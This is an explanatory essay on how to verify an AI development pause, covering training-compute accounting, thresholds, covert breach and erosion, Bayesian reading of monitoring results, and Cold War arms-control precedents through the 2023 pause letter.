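# How to tell whether an AI pause has failed: defection by states and companies, and the limits of verification

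## What a pause is and what would count as its failure

An AI pause is a commitment to stop a specified kind of AI development for a set time or until a set condition is met. A company can make this commitment alone or with others, and governments can write it into a treaty. Supporters mostly fear that AI systems are becoming more capable faster than people are learning to control them. Opponents point to the benefits a pause would delay and to rivals who might carry on. Supporters worry about rivals too. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that states may refuse to limit their own AI work if they can't trust others to do the same.

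Verification means gathering and checking evidence that parties are doing what they promised. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines it as whatever gives one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. An inspection that finds no violations may justify a lot of confidence or very little.

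### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a huge collection of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training builds or improves a model. A computer repeatedly runs text or other data through the model, measures how wrong its predictions are, and slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question.

A pause and its failure are both defined in terms of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. FLOP per second measures the speed of a chip or a data centre, and the two are easy to mix up because people write them almost identically. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide "pause button" for large training runs that uses both measures. It would limit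 the total FLOP of a training run and the speed of any cluster of chips that could carry out a large one.

For the common kind of language model, a short formula gives the total. It appears in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025):

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backward to find how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So a model with 30 billion parameters and 5.6 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (30 × 10⁹) × (5.6 × 10¹²) FLOP, or almost exactly 10²⁴.

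The same number can also be calculated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission gives an example using the H100, a chip that the American company Nvidia released in 2022. The H100 is now a common unit of comparison, and an "H100-equivalent" is any computing capacity equal to one of them. In the Commission's example, the chip has a top speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second, and training is assumed to use half of that. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take about 560,000 chip-hours, which is a little over three weeks on a thousand H100s or four years on sixteen. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes a proposed treaty that would require owners to register any cluster larger than sixteen H100s.

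An inspector can compare two estimates of the computing used, one based on the developer's description of its model and the other on chip records from the building. If the description implies 10²⁴ FLOP and the records imply three times as much, the difference needs explaining. Smaller gaps mean less, since the Commission itself accepts estimates within 30%.

A compute threshold is a number of FLOP, or of chips, above which a rule applies. The European Union's AI Act sets one at 10²⁵ FLOP. Developers may train models above it, but they must notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties, including testing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains why regulators like such thresholds. Developers can estimate training compute before they start, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks both cost and, roughly, ability.

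Erben and colleagues describe how the link between a model's initial training and its ability has weakened, as developers let models compute for longer before answering and use existing models to write training data for new ones. Both practices use inference to produce gains that once came from training.

A pause agreement therefore has to specify which computing counts toward the total. Under the Commission's guidelines, a developer who generates a hundred private training samples and keeps the best ten must count the computing used to generate all hundred, but need not count exploratory research that only teaches the staff a better method. That exemption may be sensible for a reporting law, but if the drafters of a pause copied it, a company could use enormous amounts of computing on experiments and still report a total of zero.

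### Three policies that share a name

The simplest kind of pause is a halt to large training runs. The parties choose a compute threshold and train nothing above it. Existing models stay in use, and researchers can keep testing ideas at small scale. The pause button proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues is one example. This kind of pause appeals to inspectors because large training runs use many specialised chips and a lot of power for weeks or months, which gives them something big to look for.

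A halt to research goes further. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) argues that a lasting halt must cover research, because AI progress depends on computing, data and algorithms, and limits on computing alone would not stop data and algorithms from improving. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which combines a halt to research with controls on chips. The treaty has no fixed end date and would last until development can go ahead without the dangers the paper describes. Including research makes a pause harder to inspect, because an experiment may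 need only a handful of chips and an idea needs none.

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development without stopping it. It is not strictly a pause, but people discuss it as one. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, also has a pacing plan.

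Pacing is hard to test because "slower" means slower than what would otherwise have happened. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, estimates that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months over the past decade. Suppose a company promises to slow down, and the computing used in its largest training run then doubles every nine months. The company has kept its promise if the old trend would otherwise have continued. But its computing use is still growing by a factor of about two and a half each year, and a critic who looks only at that growth will see no restraint. Unless they agree on a forecast of growth without the promise, the company and its critic may never settle whether it slowed down.

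### What the parties have to settle first

If a company announces that it is "pausing frontier AI development", nobody could show that it had broken its word, because the phrase doesn't rule out any specific activity. Al Ramiah and colleagues make the general point that verification has no benchmark without clear rules. Five things need to be settled before anyone can test whether a pause is being kept.

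Whether a pause has failed depends partly on whom it binds. A company has subsidiaries, contractors and cloud suppliers, and a government has firms on its territory that it may not control. Baker and colleagues list attribution as an open problem, including how to tell whether a company that breaks international rules has its government's backing. If the agreement covers only governments, an act attributed to a private company may not count as a breach.

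The terms of a pause also need to define what is barred, with a numerical threshold, a rule for counting toward it, and a way to deal with a party that splits a forbidden training run into smaller permitted ones. Nuclear inspectors have long faced a similar problem. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons, distinguishes abrupt diversion, where a state takes a bomb's worth of material at once, from protracted diversion, where it takes a little at a time. The AI counterpart of protracted diversion would be a series of training runs, each under the threshold and each starting from the model the last one produced, all of which would be allowed under a rule that counted each run separately.

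A pause agreement needs to define when the pause starts and ends. A training run may already be under way on the day the pause begins. If the pause ends on a condition ("until it is safe") rather than a date, someone needs the authority to decide whether the condition has been met.

The parties also need a baseline, which is a dated record of the chips, sites and models that exist when the pause starts, and of what those models can do. Without a baseline, inspectors cannot tell a new chip from an old one, or a model trained last week from one finished months ago. A data centre is a declared site if its owner has reported it to the monitors, and an undeclared site if nobody has.

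Finally, a pause needs rules about evidence that settle which records outsiders will see, how soon, and what response each finding sets off. The IAEA offers a pattern here too. It has fixed a "significant quantity", 8 kilograms for plutonium, as the approximate amount from which someone might make a bomb. It estimates how long a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts, so that inspectors know how fast they must work. It then sets a required probability of detecting the diversion of that quantity within a given period. An AI pause could have a similar target, such as an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP within ninety days. These figures are invented, but anyone who claims that a pause is verifiable ought to be able to supply real ones.

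The rules of evidence should also cover refusal to cooperate. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal a violation in its own right, even though refusing inspection is not the same as training a model. They add that nuclear practice allows inspectors to presume the worst when a party refuses. When a finding is merely odd, they suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site more closely, then demand more intrusive access, and in an extreme case ask the party to switch off its chips during the investigation.

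With these details added, the company's announcement might say that from 1 January to 31 December 2027, the company, its subsidiaries and anyone it pays will add no more than 10²⁴ FLOP of training to any model or its descendants. An auditor would hold a list of the company's chips and models as of 31 December 2026, could read the usage logs of every listed chip, and would publish any refusal of access as a breach. This is still a modest promise, and the auditor could not check chips missing from the list, but the terms are specific enough that someone outside the company could detect a breach.

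Precise wording also lets outsiders name falsification signals, which are observations, specified in advance, that would be much more likely if the pause had failed than if it were holding. They need to be specified in advance because, after the event, almost any ambiguous fact will fit what an observer already believed.

### Withdrawal, breach and erosion

Defection means doing what the pause forbids, or leaving the pause, while others still keep to it. A party can defect openly or secretly. A pause can also fail without any defection.

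Open withdrawal is defection that a party announces or does not try to hide, so the other parties can detect it without an investigation. They need to know how much warning they will get and how quickly the party that left can restart, which depends on the chips and staff it kept ready.

In a covert breach, a party secretly does forbidden work while claiming to comply. It may do this at a declared site, by disguising a training run as something else, or at an undeclared one. As Baker and colleagues set out, verifiers must therefore confirm both that the declared computing did what its owner reported and that no large undeclared computing exists. Doing one of these very well does not make up for neglecting the other. If monitors would catch 80% of breaches at declared sites but only 20% elsewhere, a careful cheat will go elsewhere and face a 20% chance of being caught.

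Erosion is growth in AI capability that continues while every party keeps to the letter of the pause. Suppose the parties cap training runs at 10²⁵ FLOP and, as an illustrative rate, better methods halve the compute needed for any given level of capability each year. After three years, a run at the cap would produce a model that would have taken eight times as much compute when the pause began, and no party could be accused of cheating. Improvements in inference could raise capability further, since the cap covers only training. Erben and colleagues advise regulators against using a compute threshold to track a fixed level of capability over time, which is how a pause with a fixed cap would use it. They would instead use the threshold to identify the ten or twenty most advanced models of the day.

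A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective as methods improve, so the natural response is to lower it. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that an expert panel revise it regularly, guided by tests that show when models reach a known level of performance with less computing than before. But lowering the threshold also makes a covert breach easier to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the tasks of an enforcement system and concludes that the search for hidden computing is the first to become unworkable as the threshold falls, because smaller facilities look more like ordinary buildings and there are more buildings to check.

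Baker and colleagues raise a related difficulty with rules in general. Even if inspectors could prove that a model used fewer than a certain number of FLOP, staying under that limit might not prevent the harm the rule was meant to prevent.

### When the promise holds and the strategy fails

We judge whether a pause has failed as a strategy by what it was meant to achieve, so the strategy can survive a breach by one party or fail without one.

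A pause may survive a breach. A small secret project with a fraction of the world's chips might make slow progress, and the other parties might find it and shut it down before it mattered. But they might also stop complying in return, which is one of the responses that Baker and colleagues list. If several parties do so, a minor violation can end a pause that could have survived it.

The strategy can also fail even if everyone complies. Most advocates of a pause want time for research on controlling AI, better monitoring, laws and institutions. If none of that gets done, the parties will face the same problem when the pause ends. They may even be worse off, because a company that spends the pause building data centres can resume with a much larger training run as soon as it ends, and a limit on the leaders gives followers time to catch up, leaving more contenders at the frontier. Inspectors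 who only count FLOP would not detect any of this. To judge whether the pause has failed in this way, the parties need to have written down at the outset what they meant to achieve and by when.

### What silence is worth

If monitors watch a pause for a year and raise no alarm, we can estimate the chance that a covert breach has happened anyway by using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. The calculation needs three numbers. The prior is the chance of a covert breach as estimated before the monitoring. The detection probability is the chance that the system raises an alarm when a breach is under way. The false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises one when no breach has happened.

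All the inputs here are illustrative; none is an estimate of any real system. Take a prior of 10%, a false-alarm rate of 5% and a detection probability of 80%, and imagine a thousand pauses with these odds. A hundred contain a breach, and the monitors catch 80 of those and miss 20. The other 900 are clean, but 45 of them set off an alarm anyway and 855 stay quiet. Of the 125 alarms, 80 are real:

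P(breach, given an alarm) = 80 / (80 + 45) = 64%

P(breach, given silence) = 20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%

When the monitors report nothing, the chance of a breach falls from 10% to 2.3%. If they caught only 20% of breaches, with everything else unchanged, they would miss 80 of the hundred, and the chance would fall only to 80 / (80 + 855), or about 8.6%.

| Detection probability | Chance of a breach after an alarm | Chance of a breach after silence |
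|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 31% | 8.6% |

A year in which the weak system detected no violations has changed the estimate by less than 1.5 percentage points. A government that had expected cheating would still expect it, and one that trusted its partner would have little new reason for that trust, so both could cite the same clean record in support of opposite views.

More than a third of alarms from the better monitors are false, and the proportion rises when breaches are rare. If the prior probability of a breach is 1%, an alarm means only a 14% chance that one has occurred. Teachers who use software to spot machine-written essays face the same problem. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays. When only 1% of all essays are machine-written, only about 16% of those it flags are. An alarm during a pause is therefore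 a reason to begin an escalating series of questions and inspections, but seldom a reason to skip to the last step.

More layers of monitoring help, up to a point. Six systems that each catch 20% of breaches would together catch about 74%, provided that they fail independently. If none of the six raised an alarm, the 10% probability of a breach would fall to just under 4%. But a compliant party would then face at least one false alarm about 26% of the time. The independence is also doubtful, since a state able to hide a data centre from satellites has probably also thought about what its employees and electricity bills could reveal. Repeated years without an alarm may not be independent evidence either, because whatever hid a breach in the first year may well hide it in the second.

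The history of nuclear arms control provides evidence to use in place of invented numbers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the strongest verification systems in wide use have had no known major failures and detected each of the few known serious attempts at violation. Earlier, weaker systems missed major violations. A violation that nobody ever discovered would not appear in this count. But the violations that the older systems missed did eventually come to light, which is some reason to think that the newer systems have not missed many.

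No AI pause has a record like that. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many of the technologies they describe had yet to be built or stress-tested. The detection probability of an untested system is a guess. One way to measure it is to stage breaches with the parties' consent but without warning the monitors, and count how many the monitors find.

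## Two earlier bans: nuclear tests resumed in the open, biological weapons made in secret

Two Cold War agreements failed in ways that an AI pause might. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons from 1958 to 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it was starting again. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, but it went on developing them in secret for nearly twenty years while denying it. A third agreement, signed by the two superpowers in 1974, limited the size of underground nuclear tests. American officials spent most of the 1980s accusing the Soviet Union of violations that probably never happened.

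### The test moratorium of 1958–61

Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers held 231 tests in the atmosphere, and the fallout alarmed people around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) uses declassified American documents to trace what followed. At the end of March 1958 the Soviet Union announced it was halting its tests, which put pressure on President Eisenhower to do the same. Western and Soviet scientists met in Geneva that summer to work out how to police a ban. The day after they finished, on 22 August, Eisenhower offered to stop testing for a year if the Soviet Union and Britain did too. Talks on a permanent ban were to open on 31 October, and all three countries held last-minute tests in September and October.

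The moratorium rested on separate national statements rather than a treaty, and the statements did not match. In 1959 the Americans and British extended their suspension of testing to the end of the year, and Time magazine reported that the Soviet Union then promised not to test until another country did. At the end of December Eisenhower announced that the American commitment would expire on the 31st. The United States would then be "free" to resume testing, though it would voluntarily hold off while talks continued. From January 1960, therefore, the United States could test without breaking a promise, and the Soviet Union could do the same once another country had tested.

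France arguably met that condition. It had never joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960 and three more by the end of April 1961. France was an American ally, so Soviet officials could argue that the West was still testing while the Soviet Union was not.

In the spring of 1960, negotiators were close to a treaty that would have banned all nuclear tests except small underground ones, with a moratorium on those while scientists studied how to detect them. The leaders planned to settle the remaining numbers at a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed. The existing test moratorium continued for another sixteen months with no agreed end date.

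By the summer of 1961 both sides were under pressure to test. Kennedy, the new president, had met the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, in a chilly meeting, and the two countries were in a crisis over West Berlin. In late July Kennedy decided to prepare for tests "not earlier than 1962". The State Department's *August 1961*, a list of documents from that month, includes a secret request on 8 August for a standby plan to resume testing.

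Khrushchev acted first, announcing through the Soviet news agency TASS at 7 p.m. Washington time on 30 August that testing would resume. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that evening, the American government already knew through intelligence channels and had begun drafting its reply. In the reply, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, the United States accused the Soviet government of abandoning serious negotiations so that it would be free to test.

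The first Soviet explosion came on 1 September. After the third, a few days later, Kennedy ordered underground tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American programme, could not arrange a large one before 15 September, and the bomb it exploded that day had a yield of only 2.6 kilotons, equivalent to 2,600 tons of TNT. On 30 October the Soviet Union set off a 50-megaton bomb, nearly twenty thousand times as powerful. The United States did not resume tests in the atmosphere until April 1962. The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

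### The warnings

In August 1961, newspaper readers could see that the moratorium was weak. The United States had declared itself free to test, France was testing, the Geneva talks had stalled and Berlin was in crisis. Late that month Kennedy wrote to his ambassador in India that the Soviets had "lost interest in any effective treaty".

None of this showed who would leave the pause or when. A Soviet analyst who had read Kennedy's papers in early August would have expected the Americans to leave first. Kennedy told his National Security Council that month that "We should clearly resume testing fairly soon". Preparation was a poor sign that the pause had failed, because a government that hoped to keep it but distrusted its rival would prepare too.

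A test series takes more than two days to organise, so the Soviets had presumably been preparing for some time before the broadcast, and more specific evidence must have existed. But the control system that diplomats were debating in Geneva would not have picked up these preparations, because its instruments were designed to detect explosions. American acoustic sensors detected the first Soviet test almost immediately, but by then the pause was over.

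The country that withdrew also gained a head start. The Americans needed two weeks to carry out a small underground test and almost eight months to resume testing in the atmosphere, although Kennedy's reluctance accounts for part of that delay. In an AI pause, the equivalent preparations would be keeping a team together, keeping a cluster ready and planning a training run in advance. Monitors who wanted advance warning of a withdrawal would have to track these preparations and agree beforehand how much preparation counted as an ordinary precaution.

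### Control posts, earthquakes and muffled tests

The Geneva scientists studied four ways to detect a nuclear test: sampling the air for radioactive debris, and recording sound waves, seismic waves and electromagnetic signals. They proposed a network of 170 control posts in and around Eurasia and North America. They concluded it would detect atmospheric tests down to one kiloton and 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. They left unclear who would staff the posts and how the organisation in charge would decide whether a suspicious event called for an inspection.

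Underground nuclear tests and earthquakes both shake the ground, so one can be mistaken for the other. In the autumn of 1958 the United States held a series of underground tests called Hardtack II. Air Force analysts concluded from the data that small explosions were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought, and that there were far more earthquakes of the relevant size. When American diplomats presented these findings in January 1959, the Soviet delegation called them a diversion. Burr and Montford recount that the analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, and that a re-evaluation found the mistake only several years later because the work was so highly classified.

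Another American argument was that tests could be muffled. Albert Latter, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity could in theory make the signal sent into the surrounding rock 200 times weaker, so a 100-kiloton test would look like a half-kiloton one. Robert Bacher, a physicist who led a review for the government, doubted that anyone would do it, because a 10-kiloton test would need a hole of about a million cubic metres. But he found no flaw in the theory, and Eisenhower concluded in July 1959 that controlling underground tests "appeared impossible".

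Thirty years later, *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, said virtually all experts thought that even a country determined to cheat could not hide a test above 10 kilotons from a good seismic network. Below 10 kilotons muffling might work, and below one or two there was no convincing evidence that monitors could reliably identify a muffled test. Latter's physics was sound, but muffling threatened a ban on small tests far more than a ban on large ones.

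On-site inspections were supposed to settle the doubtful cases, and the governments haggled over how many to allow. In 1960 the Americans wanted to inspect a fifth of the unidentified seismic events above a certain magnitude in the Soviet Union, or about twenty a year, which implies roughly a hundred such events. The Soviets offered three inspections. Suppose that inspectors chose events at random and always recognised a test when they reached the site. The chance of catching at least one of five secret tests in a year would be:

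With twenty inspections: 1 − 0.80⁵ ≈ 67%

With three inspections: 1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 14%

Inspectors with good intelligence would do better than chance. The result also depends on the number of earthquakes. With fifty unidentified events instead of a hundred, three inspections would give a 27% chance. So if these estimates used the Air Force's inflated earthquake counts, they made the Soviet offer look less useful than it was.

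In *Proving the Negative*, which draws lessons from arms control for AI, Daley (2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Americans were asking for seven inspections and the Soviets were still offering three. Daley argues that each figure reflected how much doubt a government would accept, not seismology. Khrushchev had another reason to keep inspectors out. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

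The treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground, where inspections mattered most. Fallout from the superpowers' tests ended, but the two countries legally continued developing weapons through underground tests. A ban on large AI training runs could likewise push developers towards whatever it left out.

### A false alarm that lasted a decade

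The 1974 agreement, called the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Both countries said they were observing it, although the United States did not ratify it until 1990. In the meantime American monitors had to judge the size of Soviet explosions from seismic waves. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general form of the equation they used:

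magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + bias correction

The constants A and B came from earlier explosions in Nevada and the Sahara. But the rock deep below Nevada is unusually hot and absorbs much of the seismic energy, while the rock below the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, is cold and transmits it well. The same bomb therefore produces a stronger signal in Kazakhstan, and without a correction the formula overestimates its yield. In 1965, American scientists had set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, where the rock also transmits seismic energy well, and the Nevada formula put it at 300 kilotons.

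When the limit took effect in 1976, the Air Force began reporting Soviet tests well above it. The next year, its scientific panel agreed that the formula needed a correction, but recommended one only about half as large as the data suggested because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. Because the scale is logarithmic, half the correction removes only the square root of the error. If the uncorrected formula doubled every yield, a legal 150-kiloton test would read as 300 kilotons without the correction and about 212 kilotons with half of it. From 1981 until 1990, the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

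The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* made the accusers' case, arguing that President Carter's administration had changed its assumptions to avoid a confrontation, and that Soviet tests soon appeared to break the limit again by about a factor of two. A government that changes its assumptions after they point to a violation does need a good reason. The administration had one, because the Alaskan explosion had revealed the problem nine years before the treaty was signed.

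The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests could have central estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. Roughly as many American tests looked too large when analysts measured them the same way. Any set of tests close to a limit will produce some readings above it, and the office judged the overall pattern consistent with compliance. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, also blamed the cheating claims on a failure to account properly for the geology. Van der Vink directed the office's study, so these sources overlap a little, and Paine worked for an environmental group. But Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designed American bombs, had studied the statistics and reached the same conclusion.

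The United States was partly responsible for the dispute. Under the treaty, the two countries were to exchange data, including the yields of past tests, once they had ratified it. The data would have helped to determine the correction. But the Senate delayed ratification because some members doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests well enough, so the data did not arrive until June 1988.

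That year the two governments held a Joint Verification Experiment, in which scientists from each country attended a test at the other's site. The Reagan administration favoured CORRTEX, a method that estimates a bomb's yield from how fast the shock wave crushes a cable buried nearby. At the Nevada test, CORRTEX measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the limit. TASS reported an American "violation" and said that distant Soviet seismometers had measured 140 kilotons. The State Department insisted that the test was legal, and it probably was, since an excess of that size is well within the method's error.

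The Senate Intelligence Committee says the presidents signed new verification rules in June 1990, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the joint experiments made ratification possible that December. Van der Vink and Paine think politics mattered more, and that the Reagan and Bush administrations emphasised the uncertainties because they wanted to keep testing.

The false alarms in the earlier Bayes calculation were independent, but the seismic bias was the same every time, so each Soviet test near the limit could produce the same mistake. People monitoring an AI pause could make a similar mistake if they estimated computing from electricity use with a formula based on one company's chips. A country with less efficient chips would use more electricity for the same work, so it would seem to be doing more training than it was. A joint experiment could correct this by running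 a job of known size at each site while both sides took measurements. Bucknall and Siddiqui (2025) cite the 1988 experiment as a precedent for technical cooperation on AI between rivals.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention forbids states to develop or produce biological weapons. It came into force in 1975 without any system of inspections. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) describes how Soviet leaders decided at about the same time to build a large new programme based on genetic engineering. The Soviet programme started in about 1972, the year the treaty opened for signature. A monitor looking for a change in Soviet behaviour after 1975 would therefore have had no period of compliance to compare it with.

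Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the programme. Some belonged to Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian pharmaceutical work. Estimates of Biopreparat's staff depend on who is counted. The Irish Times' *Revealed secret Soviet plans for biological weapons* describes several thousand scientists and technicians, while *Sons of Biopreparat*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, gives 30,000 employees, including those who worked on vaccines. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the whole programme was ten times larger than American or British intelligence had thought.

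Outsiders got one strong hint in April 1979, when anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people with a military microbiology facility, and killed at least 66 people. Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again* reports that the military did not tell even the local health authorities what they were dealing with. The KGB confiscated hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which was hard to rule out because anthrax had long infected livestock in the region. As late as 1988, Soviet doctors presented the meat story in the United States, and several scientists who heard them thought it plausible.

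Some of those scientists reached Sverdlovsk in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, reconstructed the outbreak from a government list of the dead, gravestones, autopsy notes and interviews with families. They plotted where 66 patients had probably been during the day in the first week of April. Nearly all had lived or worked in a narrow strip that ran about four kilometres from the military facility. Five victims who neither lived nor regularly worked in that part of the city had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, beginning on Monday 2 April. Farther out, animals had died in six villages along the same line.

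The researchers then checked wind records. Between the start of the classes and the first recorded illness, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, and it seldom did so again that month. They concluded that anthrax had escaped from the facility into the air on 2 April. The wind records came from an archive in Colorado, but for thirteen years Western investigators had lacked the victims' addresses and workplaces. A short visit with access to the hospitals could have supplied them.

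The study showed where the anthrax came from, but an accident at a vaccine laboratory could have produced the same map. Evidence of the programme's purpose came from people such as Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the system from the inside. His case helps explain why AI verification proposals so often include whistleblower programmes.

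The Soviet government still didn't admit to the program. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published internal documents in which officials discussed how to keep up the cover story. The American and British ambassadors protested in May 1990, but that August the Soviet foreign minister's talking points still read "We have no biological weapons." Hoffman also found that officials had misled one another and President Gorbachev. A leader's sincere assurance may therefore be weak evidence that a country is complying. British and American experts visited some sites in January 1991 and left more suspicious.

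In May 1992 Russian newspapers quoted President Boris Yeltsin as saying the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause" of the outbreak. Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, also acknowledged in 1992 that the programme had broken the treaty. Zilinskas notes that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying it.

### What a training run gives away

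A large AI training run is easier to find than a weapons laboratory and harder to identify than a nuclear explosion.

| Activity | What outsiders may detect | What it can look like | When the evidence appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground nuclear test | Seismic waves | An earthquake or mining blast | Soon after the explosion |
| Biological weapons work | Accidents, or insiders who talk | Vaccine or drug production | Often years later |
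| Large AI training run | Chips, buildings, power and cooling | Permitted training, or inference | Possibly during the run |

Daley places AI computing between the nuclear and biological cases for this reason. A large cluster is easy to spot, but it can serve customers, run permitted research or do military work. Satellite images may show the data centre but not what it computes. Research that needs only a few chips is closer to the biological case.

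Detecting a forbidden nuclear test an hour late is still useful, because a country usually needs a series of tests. But by the time a forbidden training run has finished, its owner may have copied the model elsewhere, and shutting the data centre would not remove those copies. Daley argues that a system that detects a run only at that stage provides information but no warning.

Khrushchev's fear of inspectors also applies to AI. To check that a run is below a threshold, a monitor might ask for chip inventories, network traffic and details of the work. The same information could also show a rival how quickly a country can assemble computing power and where its bottlenecks are. Daley describes a possible cycle in which governments restrict access because they fear spying, the restrictions leave doubts, and opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access.

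Daley's remedy is monitoring that lets the inspected side check exactly what information leaves the building, though nobody has shown that this would work against a determined state. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests special-purpose hardware in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests without exposing private data. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study by Chinese, American and other researchers, says that the available methods differ in maturity and need more testing.

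### Borrowing from nuclear inspectors

The IAEA has worked on similar problems for decades. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined whether 24 of the tools the agency uses to evaluate national nuclear programmes could have AI equivalents. The agency combines states' reports, inspectors' findings and information from other sources, so a false statement in one may conflict with evidence from another. This approach doesn't depend on radioactivity, and Krawec recommends it for AI.

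Krawec discusses three tools in detail and rates their feasibility. A database of public information gets the highest rating. The agency's own version collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Independent researchers could build one for AI without permission from any government or company. Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because AI companies already publish documents about their models but choose what to leave out. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre gets a low rating, because it would need an organisation with the power to demand one.

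The inventory is the closest copy of nuclear accounting. Inspectors compare what a site should contain with what they find there. Applied to chips, the sum would be:

missing chips = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If a site began with 10,000 chips, received 2,000 and sent away 500, it should have 11,500. If it has only 11,400, its operator has to explain the missing 100. This method works for plutonium and chips because nobody can copy them, but it fails for models, which anyone with access can duplicate. It also doesn't show how the chips were used, so inspectors would still need records of that.

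Krawec's ratings measure how easily someone could set up each tool, and they would differ if they measured the chance of catching a covert breach. In 1980, a database of public sources on Sverdlovsk would have held Western press reports of a suspicious epidemic alongside articles in Soviet medical and veterinary journals blaming bad meat. Voluntary reporting would have added Soviet denials. An inventory can expose a false declaration because an inspector can go in and count, but no international agency yet has the authority to do that in an AI data centre.

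## Written promises to pause, from the 2023 letter to company safety policies

The three nuclear powers of 1958 each said publicly that they would stop testing, but no AI company made a comparable announcement after the best-known call for an AI pause. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published that call on 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier. The institute wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange that quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, which independent experts would audit.

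A week after the letter's date, Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, including Elon Musk and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. By early May there were 27,565. The institute had some trouble verifying the signatures. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explains that the letter leaked early and that people maliciously added false names.

The letter's terms were too loose for anyone to check. "More powerful than GPT-4" is a capability threshold, and a developer can't be sure how capable a model is until it has trained at least part of it. Outsiders couldn't convert the threshold into FLOP either, because OpenAI had not published how much compute it used to train GPT-4. The letter named no inspector and didn't list the key actors.

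### Six months without a pause

Musk had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada two weeks before the letter's date. He launched it publicly that July as xAI, a competitor to OpenAI, and it released its first model in November. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, and reported in December that the model's largest version beat GPT-4 on most tests.

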